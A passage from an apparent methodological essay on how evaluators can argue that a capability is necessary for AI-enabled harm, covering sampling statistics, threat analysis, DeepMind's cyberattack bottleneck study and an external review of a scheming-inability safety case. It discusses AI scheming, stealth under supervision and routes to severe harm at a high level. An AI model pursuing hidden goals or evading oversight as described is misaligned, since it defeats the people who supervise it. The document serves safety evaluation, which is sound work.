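The finding from the successes is the same in all five rows, so an evaluator who has read only the successes cannot tell which row describes her case. If she uses a model-level score for C, she automatically treats her case as the top row.

A simple measure of trivialness is the share of failures that lack C, which is 1/36 (about 3%) in the second row and 26/36 (about 72%) in the fourth. Goertz (2006), in *Assessing the Trivialness, Relevance, and Relative Importance of Necessary or Sufficient Conditions*, develops measures of how trivial and how relevant a condition is, both for two-by-two tables and for fuzzy sets, in which a case can partly belong to a category. He applies them to Skocpol's book, among other examples.

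The calculation is sensitive to how the evaluator reads the failures. Suppose C is present in all 36 failures. She reads the successes carefully by hand but checks the failures with a scanner that misses C in six of them. The result drops from 1 to 0.04, below the conventional 5% threshold, and a trivial condition looks informative. She should use the same method for both groups, preferably without knowing which attempts succeeded.

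The calculation also treats every attempt as independent evidence. If the 24 successes count as only about five, because 20 of them belong to one route family, the fourth row becomes 5 successes with C, 10 failures with C and 26 failures without it. The probability is then about 0.004, which is still small but a million times larger than 4 in a billion.

### What a low probability leaves open

A low probability is evidence that C is associated with success in this suite, but not that the successes needed C. Dion's complaint about comparing successes with failures still applies, because the closing message would be in the bottom row of the table, with the most impressive result possible, and the ability to read would be in the top row.

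Lateral movement could produce the same pattern as the closing message. It usually comes late in an attack, after the model has got into a first machine. If the model gets stuck at the login page in 26 attempts, all 26 will lack lateral movement because they failed early, and they would lack it even if every task had an easy alternative further along. An evaluator can check for this by noting how far each failed attempt got. A failure in which the model reached the point where C would normally come in, tried something else and failed is much more informative than one that ended at the login page.

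### Empty cells from skewed data

Dul's method, which can handle conditions and outcomes with many levels as well as yes-or-no ones, has faced a similar criticism. The analyst plots the outcome against the condition and looks at the upper left corner, where cases with a high outcome but a low level of the condition would appear. The larger the empty area in that corner relative to the whole plot, the larger the estimated effect.

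The criticism is that the corner can be empty even when the two variables are unrelated. If most cases have a high level of the condition and most have a low outcome, very few will combine a low level of the condition with a high outcome. The same happens with a yes-or-no capability. Suppose a model uses C in 95% of its attempts and succeeds in 10%, and the two are unrelated. Only 0.5% of attempts would be successes without C, so about 74% of 60-attempt suites would contain none. Evaluators often test difficult tasks on a model that uses the same capability in nearly every attempt, so they should expect many empty cells of this kind.

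Dul and colleagues responded with a permutation test. *Data analysis*, a chapter of Dul's book, explains that the test keeps the observed values but shuffles which outcome goes with which level of the condition. The software computes the size of the empty area after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of arrangements in which the empty area is at least as large as in the real data. Small samples limit how low the p-value can go. Three cases have only six possible arrangements, so the minimum is 1/6, or 0.167. With four cases there are 24 arrangements, and the minimum is 1/24, or 0.042. Large samples have too many arrangements to try them all, so the software tries a random selection, perhaps 10,000.

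When C and success are both yes-or-no, each shuffle either leaves the forbidden cell (success without C) empty or doesn't, so the permutation test is equivalent to the hypergeometric calculation. The test does account for skewness. In the example with 35 failures that have C, it gives a p-value of 0.6, so the empty cell is weak evidence that C is necessary.

As the table above shows, the test's p-value falls as C becomes less common among the failures. It is lowest when C is present in every success and no failure, which makes C look sufficient as well as necessary. A test designed to find conditions that are necessary but not sufficient therefore gives its strongest results for conditions that look like both. For the same reason, a high p-value is not evidence against necessity. Oxygen is necessary, for example, but would get a p-value of 1 because it is present in every failure as well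 as every success.

*Data analysis* counts a large number of cases with neither the condition nor the outcome as support for a necessity hypothesis, whereas the book Schneider reviewed advises leaving them out. The two positions are compatible if the cases are used only to judge whether the empty corner could be due to chance. Dul also asks for theoretical support and a large enough effect in addition to the p-value.

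### Which failures are relevant

The number of failures depends partly on how the researcher counts them. Geddes's table has no count for the cell with neither a defeat nor a revolution. Sekhon estimated it by dividing history into 20-year blocks, to match Geddes's time limit. The four countries that appear only in that cell gave about 34 blocks, and all the countries together gave about 67. Without a defeat, the rate of revolution was about 1 in 18 on the smaller count and 1 in 34 on the larger, compared with 1 in 8 after a defeat. Both counts suggest that foreign threat makes revolution more likely, but not that revolution requires it. Sekhon adds that counting single years instead would make the rate without a defeat even lower.

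An evaluator can create failures just as easily by adding hard tasks. In *The Possibility Principle*, Mahoney and Goertz (2004) propose that researchers select negative cases, meaning cases in which the outcome did not occur, only if the outcome was possible. The United States had no social revolution in 1900, but few people would think this tests a theory of revolutions, because a revolution there was hardly possible.

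For a suite, the rule means that the evaluator learns little about C from a task no current system could complete by any means. Suppose that in the version with 26 failures without C, 20 come from tasks whose target machine was offline because of a setup error. The model would have failed those tasks with or without C. If the evaluator removes them, 40 attempts remain, of which six lack C, and the probability rises from 4 in a billion to about 0.002. If all 26 come from broken tasks, every remaining attempt has C and the probability is 1, so the apparent evidence of an association came entirely from the setup error.

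Refusals, like those Dubois and colleagues found, need similar treatment. A refusal counts as a failure without C, but the model never tried to do the task another way, so the refusal doesn't help show what happens when C is missing.

An evaluator can misapply the rule. If C is necessary, success was impossible in every attempt without C, and excluding those attempts for that reason would discard all the failures that could show C is not trivial. She should therefore ask whether any system could have completed the task with every method allowed, including C. If another model or a human tester has completed it, the answer is yes. If nobody has, she may not know, and it would be sensible to report the calculation both with and without the doubtful tasks. The answer can also change, since next year's systems may be able to complete a task that no current system can.

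Suppose every failure passes this check and C still appears in only 10 of the 36. The evaluator can then say that C is not trivial and that chance is a very poor explanation for its presence in the 24 successes. But the calculation only reshuffles the same 60 attempts. If the model could get in on a 61st task by using a factory password, without C, the 36 failures would not reveal it. Whether she can say anything about that task depends on how the 60 tasks were chosen for the suite.

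## The case for requiring a random sample of tasks

A survey statistician would want to know how an evaluator chose 60 tasks before drawing conclusions about a 61st. Survey statisticians usually hold that a sample supports conclusions about a wider population only if it was selected at random with known probabilities. In a talk to the Washington Statistical Society, Valliant (2017) said that a probability sample has a sampling frame linked to the population and a known probability of selection for every unit. Drawing the 60 tasks at random from a catalogue of 5,000 meets both conditions, since every task in the catalogue has a 1.2% chance of selection, whereas using whatever tasks a colleague has on a server meets neither.

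Dul holds that necessity analysis, like any other method, needs a probability sample to generalize from a sample to a population, though he concedes that this may not be realistic in practice. *Sampling for NCA*, a guide to Dul's method from the Erasmus Research Institute of Management (ERIM), warns that when a convenience sample is used in place of a probability sample, "statistical inference is flawed". Dul's purposive designs do let a researcher test a necessity claim on a few hand-picked cases, but the researcher is then trying to refute the claim, not generalize it to a population.

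The standard cautionary example of nonrandom sampling is the Literary Digest's straw poll for the 1936 US presidential election. The magazine sent out 10 million ballots, got 2.3 million back and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won every state but two. Elliott and Valliant (2017), in *Inference for Nonprobability Samples*, explain that the respondents were mostly car owners, telephone owners and the magazine's own subscribers, so the poll missed many of Roosevelt's poorer supporters. Pollsters with much smaller samples predicted the winner correctly, but they used quotas rather than random selection, and quota sampling failed in 1948.

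The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) later set up a task force on samples that are not random. *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling* (Baker, Brick and colleagues, 2013) points out that the Literary Digest had named the winner correctly in every election from 1920 until 1936. A convenience sample can therefore do well for years before it fails, and so could a benchmark with a good track record. The task force describes convenience sampling but sets it aside because the method has no theory connecting the sample to a population.

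### A ceiling on the share of exceptions

If the evaluator did draw her 60 tasks at random from the catalogue, the 24 successes are a random sample of the successes she would have seen by running the model once on all 5,000 tasks.

Let p be the share of those successes that do without C. As in Dion's formula, with q = 1 − p, the chance that n separate draws all show C is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 20%, the chance of seeing C in all 24 would be 0.8²⁴, or about 0.005, so 20% is hard to believe. If p were 10%, the chance would be about 0.08, which is low but not low enough to rule 10% out by the usual standard. The statistician looks for the value of p at which the chance is exactly 0.05:

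(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 24, this is 11.7%. The evaluator can be 95% confident that at most 11.7% of the successes occur without C, meaning that if the true share were higher, more than 95% of random samples of this size would contain at least one such success. This calculation requires no prior, unlike Dion's.

When p is small, it is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

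| Successes, all showing C | 95% upper bound on the share without C | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The evaluator needs 59 successes to get the bound down to 5% and 299 to get it down to 1%. No finite n brings it to zero, so a random sample can support the claim that successes nearly always involve C, but not that they always do. Reaching zero requires running every task in the catalogue. ERIM notes that such a census makes statistical inference unnecessary. It would establish whether every success on those 5,000 tasks involved C, with each task attempted once by this model, but it would provide no evidence about tasks outside the catalogue.

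Whether "nearly always" is enough depends on how many exceptions a decision-maker can accept. Dul gives 1 in 20 as a possible limit for calling a condition "almost always necessary", admits that the number is arbitrary, and cites looser suggestions of 3 or 4 in 20. Twenty-four random successes would meet the looser limits but not 1 in 20. Even a small share of exceptions can mean many tasks. If the model would solve about 2,000 of the 5,000 tasks, a share of 11.7% would be more than 230 tasks solved without C, and a share of 1% would be 20.

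If one of the 24 successes lacked C, Dion's test would reject necessity, while the statistician's upper bound would only rise from 11.7% to about 18.3%. Both results are correct, because the statistician was estimating how common exceptions are, not claiming that there were none.

Random selection also doesn't settle everything about the population. The 36 failed tasks yielded no successful route, so they resemble households that don't respond to a survey. Elliott and Valliant report that response rates in the Pew Research Center's telephone surveys fell from 36% in 1997 to 9% in 2012, and they doubt that a sample with so few replies still counts as a probability sample. A stronger model might solve many of the 36 tasks, perhaps some of them without C.

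The evaluator has also tested only one model. Even if she had picked it at random from all models, her sample would contain one model, and for n = 1 the formula gives a bound of 95%. She can therefore infer almost nothing from the 24 successes about how many other models would find a way around C.

### Successes that come in groups

The formula includes one factor of 1 − p for each success, which is right only if the evaluator drew the successes separately. Suppose she instead drew 15 attack scenarios at random and wrote four variants of each, changing details such as the company's name and the operating system. The model solved all four variants of six scenarios and none of the others. That again makes 24 successes and 36 failures, but the 24 successes now come from six route families. If the model uses C on either all the solved variants of a scenario or none of them, n is 6, and the bound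 is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%.

Variants will often fall somewhere between exact copies and unrelated tasks. Survey statisticians deal with this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of separate draws that would carry about as much information. For n observations in groups of equal size m:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation within a family. It is 1 if members of a family always agree on whether C is present, and 0 if they agree no more often than members of different families. The results below are for 24 successes in families of four.

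| Correlation within a family (ρ) | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 15 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 9.6 | 27% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

An analyst would normally estimate ρ from the data, but this evaluator can't because all 24 successes show C, leaving no variation within or between families from which to calculate a correlation. She has to assume a value, and 1 is the cautious choice. Elliott and Valliant raise a related problem for online surveys. If different types of people visit different websites, the analyst should perhaps treat each recruitment website as a cluster, which can leave far fewer separate observations than respondents.

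Similarity between routes matters less if the evaluator drew each of the 60 tasks separately and at random. In the earlier case, 20 of the 24 successes followed much the same stolen-password route and the other four had nothing in common. With such a sample, the bound of 11.7% still holds for the share of successes in the catalogue. The stolen-password route is common in the sample because it is common among the catalogue tasks that the model can solve.

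But a share of successes counts each near-copy of an attack separately. A catalogue could contain 1,000 versions of an attack that requires C and one version of an attack that doesn't. The share of exceptions would be about 0.1%, even though one of the two kinds of attack works without C. Anyone who cares about kinds of attack will want to know how many kinds the sample missed.

### Attacks that have not turned up yet

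The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of kinds that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind.

Suppose the 24 successes fall into 12 families. Three large families account for 15 of the successes, and each of the other nine families appears once. To guess whether a 25th success would belong to a new family, the evaluator can set aside one of her 24 at random and treat it as though it were the next to arrive. It is new compared with the other 23 only if it is the sole member of its family, which is true of nine out of 24. So:

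P(next success belongs to an unseen family) ≈ families seen exactly once / n = 9 / 24 = 37.5%

All 12 families so far used C, and a new one may too. But an evaluator who expects more than a third of further successes to come from kinds of attack she has never seen should not claim to have covered the range of attacks. In the stolen-password case, only four families appear exactly once, so the estimated share is 4/24, or about 17%.

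The estimate depends on how she defines a family. If she treats every small difference as a new family, each of the 24 successes is the only one in its family and the estimate is 100%. If she puts everything that involves a network into one family, the estimate is 0%. She should settle on a definition before she counts, and it would help to report the estimate under both a finer and a coarser grouping.

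Like the upper bound, the Good–Turing estimate assumes random draws. In the suite with four variants of each scenario, no family appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, as if no families existed beyond those six. It is zero only because the evaluator chose to write variants. A suite built from the exercises of a single training course could mislead in the same way, since the course may repeat a few techniques. A low estimate would show that the suite covers nearly all of the course, but attackers can use techniques the course doesn't teach.

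### Adjusting a sample that was not random

Some statisticians reply that inference doesn't always need random selection. Baker and colleagues quote the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who observed in 1965 that astronomy, physics and chemistry had made great advances without probability sampling, and called such sampling "not a dogma, but a strategy". Inference without random selection has to rely on assumptions instead.

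In design-based inference, the random mechanism used to pick the sample justifies generalizing from it to the population. Model-based inference, of which Elliott and Valliant describe two versions, has to rely instead on a statistical model of how the sample relates to the rest of the population.

Quasi-randomization treats a convenience sample as if it had been drawn at random with unknown probabilities. The analyst estimates each unit's chance of inclusion from recorded characteristics, usually by comparing the sample with a reference sample that represents the population, and then weights the unit by the inverse of that estimate. If tasks that begin with an insider's account were a quarter as likely to enter the suite as other tasks, each one counts four times as much. According to *Review of Quasi-Randomization Approaches for Estimation from Non-probability Samples* (2023), these methods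 assume that a hidden random mechanism governed the selection. That assumption may not fit a suite made up of the tasks a colleague decided to keep on a server.

In superpopulation modelling, the analyst would instead fit a statistical model of how the use of C depends on features of a task, such as the type of network or the attacker's starting access, and use it to predict the outcome on tasks outside the suite. This works if the same relationship holds inside and outside the suite.

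Both versions require measuring whatever drove the selection. They also assume that, among tasks with the same recorded features, a task's chance of being in the suite does not depend on whether it can be solved without C. Wu (2022), in *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples*, calls an assumption of this type the most crucial one for methods that estimate the chances of selection, and explains that it cannot be tested using the sample alone.

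Adjustment can work very well. Elliott and Valliant describe how Wang and colleagues estimated the 2012 US presidential vote from a sample of nearly 350,000 Xbox users. The users were mostly white and male, and their raw answers leaned heavily towards Mitt Romney. Wang and colleagues knew each user's party and 2008 vote, which both strongly predict voting, and they took the make-up of the electorate from exit polls of more than 100,000 voters. After adjustment, their estimates closely matched the election result. Because the sample was so large, it included enough people from under-represented groups, such as older minority women, to estimate how those groups would vote.

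Adjustment has worked less well elsewhere. Before the British general election of 2015, pollsters set quotas and weights by age, sex, region, social grade and working status, and still got the result wrong. An inquiry blamed unrepresentative samples that the adjustments had failed to correct. Baker and colleagues cite at least eight studies that checked adjusted web surveys against benchmarks. These studies generally found that adjustment helped but only partly fixed the problem.

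An evaluator would have much less information than the Xbox researchers. She has only 24 successes and no equivalent of exit poll data to show what mix of harmful routes she should aim for. Weighting also couldn't change her estimate that 0% of successes do without C, because none of the 24 did, and any weighted average of 24 zeros is zero. A statistical model fitted to the same data would predict C for every task, since the data contain no exceptions.

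Weighting can still change the uncertainty. Suppose the evaluator somehow knew that half of all successful routes start from outside the network and half from an insider's account, while 20 of her 24 successes started outside and only four inside. All the exceptions might be among the routes that start inside. Four successes with C are compatible with an exception rate of up to 53% among those routes (1 − 0.05^(1/4)), which is 26% of all successful routes. So the upper bound more than doubles, from 11.7% to 26%, even if every assumption behind the adjustment holds.

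### Routes with no chance of selection

Four insider successes are few, but they show that such routes could enter the suite. Adjustment requires at least that possibility. According to Wu, every unit in the target population must have a non-zero probability of inclusion in the sample. He warns that this condition looks easy to satisfy but can be highly problematic. When it fails, the results describe a different population from the one the researcher had in mind.

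Some failures are fairly harmless. Wu gives the example of a survey of a city's adults that recruits volunteers at major shopping centres. People who stay away during the survey cannot take part, but if the visitors are roughly a random sample of the city's adults, it is mostly luck that determines who stays away. Recruitment that shuts out part of the population altogether is much worse. Elliott (2022), in *Comments on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"*, gives an example from his own field, studies that record everyday driving. One large American study recruited drivers in six regions, so drivers elsewhere had no chance of selection. Elliott repeats Wu's verdict that there is "no simple fix" for this.

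Suites of harmful tasks exclude routes in the same way. Suppose every task must run inside an isolated computer system and a script must grade it. The suite then cannot include a route in which the attacker telephones an employee and persuades her to change a payment, however many tasks the evaluator adds. Weighting cannot correct for this, because the weight is one divided by the chance of inclusion, and that chance is zero. Giving extra weight to another route would not help, because no route in the suite involves a telephone call. A statistical model could still produce a prediction for the call, but only by extrapolating from computer intrusions to a different kind of attack.

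The cost is easy to calculate if the size of the gap is known. Let w be the share of successful routes that had no chance of selection, and let b be the upper bound for the rest. Since the evaluator has no observations of the excluded routes, all of them might do without C, and the overall bound is:

w + (1 − w) × b

With w = 10% and 24 random successes from the rest, the bound is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.117, or about 20.5%. With 299 successes it is 10.9%, and with a million it is still just over 10%. More testing of the same kind can bring the bound close to w but not below it, and in practice the evaluator doesn't know w.

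A random draw from the catalogue has the same weakness, since a route that nobody put in the catalogue could not be selected. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that sampling frames for probability surveys also miss some people, but they expect the gap to be much smaller than in a convenience sample. That is reasonable for a survey of households, because governments keep censuses and address lists. Without such a list of harmful routes, an evaluator can draw a random sample from a catalogue but not from all the ways of doing the harm.

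Elliott allows that leaving out part of a population does no damage if that part resembles the rest in every respect that matters to the analysis. He thinks this is a strong assumption in general, but that it might be roughly true when the quantities of interest have little to do with the reason for the exclusion. For example, how people drive may not depend much on whether they live in one of the six regions. But whether an attack requires lateral movement depends a good deal on whether it takes place on a computer network, and that also determines whether the attack can enter the suite.

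Psychologists have long relied on a similar assumption when they run experiments on students. They argue that basic processes such as memory and perception work much the same way in everybody, so it matters little who takes part. Baker and colleagues think psychologists have overused this argument, given evidence that supposedly universal traits vary between populations. An evaluator could similarly argue that C is indispensable for reasons that apply to every route, including those she could never have put in the suite. She might be right, but she would have to support this with an understanding of how the harm works, because the 24 successes contain no information about the excluded routes.

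## The case for relying on threat analysis instead of a sample

Threat analysts would judge necessity by working out how the harm happens and which capabilities every route to it requires, rather than from the 60 tasks. They would then run test tasks to measure whether a model has those capabilities. If this works, nobody has to draw a random sample of routes, and the tasks only have to measure C accurately.

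In their insider example, Gekker and colleagues choose lateral movement this way, before any model has attempted a task. They recommend prioritizing capabilities that are bottlenecks for attackers, address the hardest parts of the work, or let an attack grow to a much larger scale. Of these, only bottlenecks come close to being necessary. For example, being able to attack 1,000 companies at once makes an attacker far more dangerous, but it isn't necessary for attacking a single company.

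### Working out what every route requires

To show that capability C is necessary for a harm, the analyst lists the routes to the harm and finds the minimal sufficient sets of capabilities for each. A set is sufficient for a route if an actor with those capabilities and the resources the route assumes can complete it. It is minimal if removing any one capability would make the route impossible. C is necessary if it belongs to every minimal set for every route, because an actor without C then never has a complete set. If even one set leaves C out, an actor with that set can cause the harm without C.

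Suppose the harm is diverting a company's payment to a criminal's account, and the analyst has found two routes. Both require C, lateral movement, to reach the computers in the accounts department. One also requires D, the ability to exploit a software flaw, and the other requires E, the ability to guess weak passwords. The minimal sets are {C, D} and {C, E}. C is in both, so it is necessary. Neither D nor E is necessary, although an attacker must have at least one of them:

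harm is possible = (C and D) or (C and E) = C and (D or E)

Then a colleague points out that a criminal could research one of the company's suppliers (F) and telephone an employee to persuade her to change the payment details (G). This adds the set {F, G}:

harm is possible = [C and (D or E)] or (F and G)

No capability is now in every set, so none is necessary.

| Minimal sets on the list | Necessary capabilities | Minimal ways to block every route |
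|---|---|---|
| {C, D} | C and D | withhold C, or withhold D |
| {C, D}, {C, E} | C | withhold C, or withhold D and E |
| {C, D}, {C, E}, {F, G} | none | withhold C and F, C and G, D, E and F, or D, E and G |

All 24 successes in the evaluator's results still used C, and if her suite contains only network tasks, the next 24 probably will too. One route without C is enough to disprove the claim, however rare the telephone call is.

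Adding a route to the list can make a capability unnecessary but can never make one necessary. An analyst with an incomplete list can therefore err only by calling too many capabilities necessary. Removing a route has the opposite effect. If the company stops accepting changes to payment details by telephone, {F, G} no longer works and C becomes necessary again, at least for that company.

Capabilities also come in degrees. Suppose the route through the software flaw requires level 4 of C on some scale, while the route through weak passwords requires only level 2. Ignoring the telephone call, the harm requires only level 2, because the necessary level is the lowest level that any route requires. An evaluator who sets the threshold at level 4 because the most common attack requires it would clear a model at level 3, which could still do the harm if it can guess passwords.

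### Bottlenecks in Google DeepMind's cyber framework

For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind used real incidents to decide which capabilities to test. They analysed more than 12,000 instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. They also drew on a public database of major cyber incidents and on detailed breach reports from the security company Mandiant. They selected attack types based on how often the attacks occur, how much damage they do, and how likely AI is to help with them.

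This gave them seven archetypes:

- phishing, which uses deceptive messages
- malware, such as ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept communications
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that nobody has yet made public
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

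The researchers divided each attack into the seven stages of a standard model called the cyberattack chain and looked for bottlenecks. They took an initial list from Mandiant's data and checked it with ten offensive security experts from Google. The experts considered 13 major attacks from 2010 or later, including the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack. Each expert took two attacks and estimated a range for the days of work and direct expenses that each stage would require from a Google security specialist of median skill working without AI. A second expert checked or commented on every estimate.

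The researchers converted the days into money at a salary of $500,000 a year. They called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the resources for the whole attack.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (out of 13) | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the tools of the attack) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance (researching the target) | 7 | 19.2% |
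| Actions on objectives (doing the damage or taking the data) | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation (using a weakness to get in) | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery (getting the tools to the target) | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control (directing the tools remotely) | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation (establishing the tools on the target's systems) | 2 | 3.2% |

Calling a stage a bottleneck in this sense means it takes a lot of resources, which is a weaker claim than calling it necessary. Installation took the smallest share of resources, but an attack that works by running software on the target's machines can't do without it. An attacker may also be able to avoid a resource-intensive stage, for example by buying a tool instead of spending months building one.

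The cost shares also depend on one another. If AI reduced the cost of weaponization to zero for an attack with the average profile in the table, the total cost would fall by more than a third, and exploitation's share would rise from 9.8% to about 15%. Exploitation would then be a bottleneck, although it would be no harder or more necessary than before.

The experts estimated the cost of repeating what the original attackers did, and the least that a sophisticated attacker might spend on each of the same stages. The study therefore can't show whether the attackers could have reached the same result without one of the stages, and Rodriguez and colleagues don't claim that it can. They want to help defenders see where AI could make attacks much cheaper, and cost is the right thing to measure for that. But it would be a mistake to assume that a bottleneck is a necessary stage and stop worrying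 about a model that can't get past it.

The researchers ran the tests on 50 hacking challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, a security company. Each challenge targets at least one bottleneck capability. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them: both of the simplest, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones, and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate ranged from about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities to 40% on operational security.

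These scores are from early 2025 and are a poor guide to what newer models can do. But no score on the 50 challenges would have changed the list of bottlenecks, because the researchers drew it up from incidents and expert estimates before choosing any tasks. They also could not have used the successes to confirm that attacks require those capabilities, because they had picked challenges that involved them. The incidents are an incomplete sampling frame, since they include only attacks that somebody attempted and Google noticed.

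### A safety case with two required capabilities

Google DeepMind made a claim much closer to strict necessity in a safety case that it published in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerned scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In outline, it argued:

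1. To cause severe harm in a given deployment, a misaligned AI needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what it is and where it is running.
2. The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, doesn't have both.
3. The model therefore cannot cause severe harm in that deployment, even if it is misaligned.

The first premise is a necessity claim. DeepMind supported it with threat modelling and published research, and used test tasks only for the second premise. Threat analysts recommend dividing the evidence this way, and the conclusion follows if both premises are true.

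A team of six led by Stephen Barrett spent about four person-months examining the case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praised how explicitly it sets out its argument but found weak support for the first premise. DeepMind had described the need for situational awareness as expert consensus and cited two sources. The reviewers found that one, a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra, supports the idea that deliberate scheming takes some situational awareness but doesn't establish how much. The other, a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also discusses ways AI systems can go wrong without any situational awareness. The reviewers concluded that these sources support at most the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety.

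The evidence about stealth was weaker. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary supervision has prevented all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so an AI under similar supervision would need comparable skill to cause it. The safety case labels the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat model or worked examples and called the argument an intuitive analogy.

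The reviewers also looked for counterexamples and chose two accidents that involved no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. The Knight Capital accident is a weak counterexample because the reviewers had defined severe harm as a loss of more than $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, and the firm's loss was less than half the $1 billion threshold.

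The reviewers then sketched three scenarios in which an employee's mistake, such as giving an AI system too much access, leads to severe harm. They listed the capabilities that the system would need in each:

| Scenario | Capabilities the reviewers considered necessary |
|---|---|
| A badly configured test environment | cybersecurity skill, long-term planning |
| A coding assistant whose work gets too little review | writing and modifying code |
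| A tool that searches for software flaws | cybersecurity skill, writing and modifying code |

No capability is in all three of these minimal capability sets. The reviewers put stealth and situational awareness in a separate column for capabilities that would help but are not necessary. The scenarios are hypothetical and the judgements are the reviewers' own, so the table is an argument against the premise but does not prove it false.

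DeepMind's headline claim is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. The claim doesn't mention scheming, but the text of the safety case is about scheming, so DeepMind could also reply that accidents are irrelevant. That reply would limit the claim to scheming, and the claim would then give no assurance about accidents. If the claim instead covers all severe harm by a misaligned system, an accident that such a system could cause by mistake is a possible counterexample. The reviewers recommended either narrowing the headline claim or adding arguments for the other pathways to harm.

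Some of their objections also apply to scheming. A system might not need situational awareness if someone has already given it the information it would otherwise have to work out. In the notation used above, a minimal set {A, B} shrinks to {B} when the surroundings supply A. If every route requires both capabilities, the developer only has to show that the model lacks one of them, but if some routes require only stealth and others only situational awareness, the developer has to show that it lacks both. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind restructure its argument in this second way.

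The second premise also had problems. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tasks were variations on a single pattern, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. A threat analyst doesn't have to sample the routes to a harm, but she still has to generalize from a set of tasks to a capability. Similar tasks provide less evidence for that generalization, just as similar routes provide less evidence in a sample of routes.

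In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reused DeepMind's argument in a safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI system to write its code. Their method requires recording defeaters, specific reasons why a claim might be false or inadequately supported. They recorded this defeater against the claim that a misaligned AI needs basic situational awareness to cause unacceptable harm: "A misaligned AI that lacks situational awareness can still cause harm." They also judged that the assumption that every scheming pathway requires both capabilities was not close enough to the truth to be a useful simplification, and recorded this as another defeater.

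Barrett and colleagues were surprised that DeepMind had not shown that all risk pathways require the two capabilities. In other safety-critical industries, engineers usually list the hazards and pathways first and build the argument around them. Barrett and colleagues plan to drop the inability argument from later versions and rely on controls instead. Barrett and Robin Bloomfield worked on both papers, so this is not an independent second opinion. The objection is a defeater, which records a doubt about the claim without proving it false, but anyone who wants to rely on the claim now has to answer it.

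### Routes missing from the list

The main objection to threat analysis is that the list of routes may be incomplete. The analyst in the payment example could not tell from {C, D} and {C, E} that {F, G} was missing. Gekker and colleagues accept that defining every threat model in advance is often infeasible, and recommend refining the list as the evaluation develops. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which considers much larger catastrophes, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue that blocking an essential step can reduce the risk from one pathway, but that an analyst must also examine the alternatives before making claims about overall risk.

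Nuclear engineers have the same difficulty. To estimate the risk of an accident at a power plant, they list the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor and calculate how likely each one is. The total covers only the sequences on the list. They call doubt about what the list leaves out "completeness uncertainty", and they treat it separately from doubts about the model's inputs or how well the model represents the plant.

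If the engineers deliberately left out a type of fire to save effort, they can estimate its contribution pessimistically and check whether it would change their decision. An AI evaluator can do something similar with a route she knows about but hasn't tested. In the payment example, she could assume the model is excellent at F and G and ask whether she would still release it. If she would, she can leave the telephone call out of the tests. If she wouldn't, she has to study the call.

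Nobody can give an estimate, even a pessimistic one, for a sequence they haven't thought of. Nuclear engineers guard against such sequences with safety margins and independent layers of protection, so that one unexpected failure doesn't lead to disaster. Barrett and colleagues include such a layer in their fictional company, where hard physical limits on the robots' output would apply whatever the code told the robots to do. These limits would reduce the harm from bad code even if it reached the robots by a route nobody had listed. In the payment example, the company could confirm each change of account with the supplier through a known contact. That would help against both the network attacks and the telephone call, whether or not C is necessary.

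Another partial remedy is to divide the harms into categories that together cover every harm. Barrett and colleagues start from the fictional company's target of keeping the probability of unacceptable harm over three months below 1 in 10,000. They allow half of this, 1 in 20,000, for harms that involve human malice and half for harms that don't. They then split the second half between scheming and mistakes, at 1 in 40,000 each. Every harm either involves human malice or doesn't, so the first division is complete by definition. The division between scheming and mistakes needs more defence, because a harm might involve both or fit neither description well. Barrett and colleagues assign mixed cases to the dominant cause, but say they have not yet tested this rule on hybrid pathways.

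An analyst can have a complete set of categories without having a complete list of routes. The category "harms that involve human malice" includes every malicious route by definition, but she can't tell from it which capabilities those routes require. To call C necessary, she needs a reason that applies to everything in the category.

### Arguments that cover a whole class of routes

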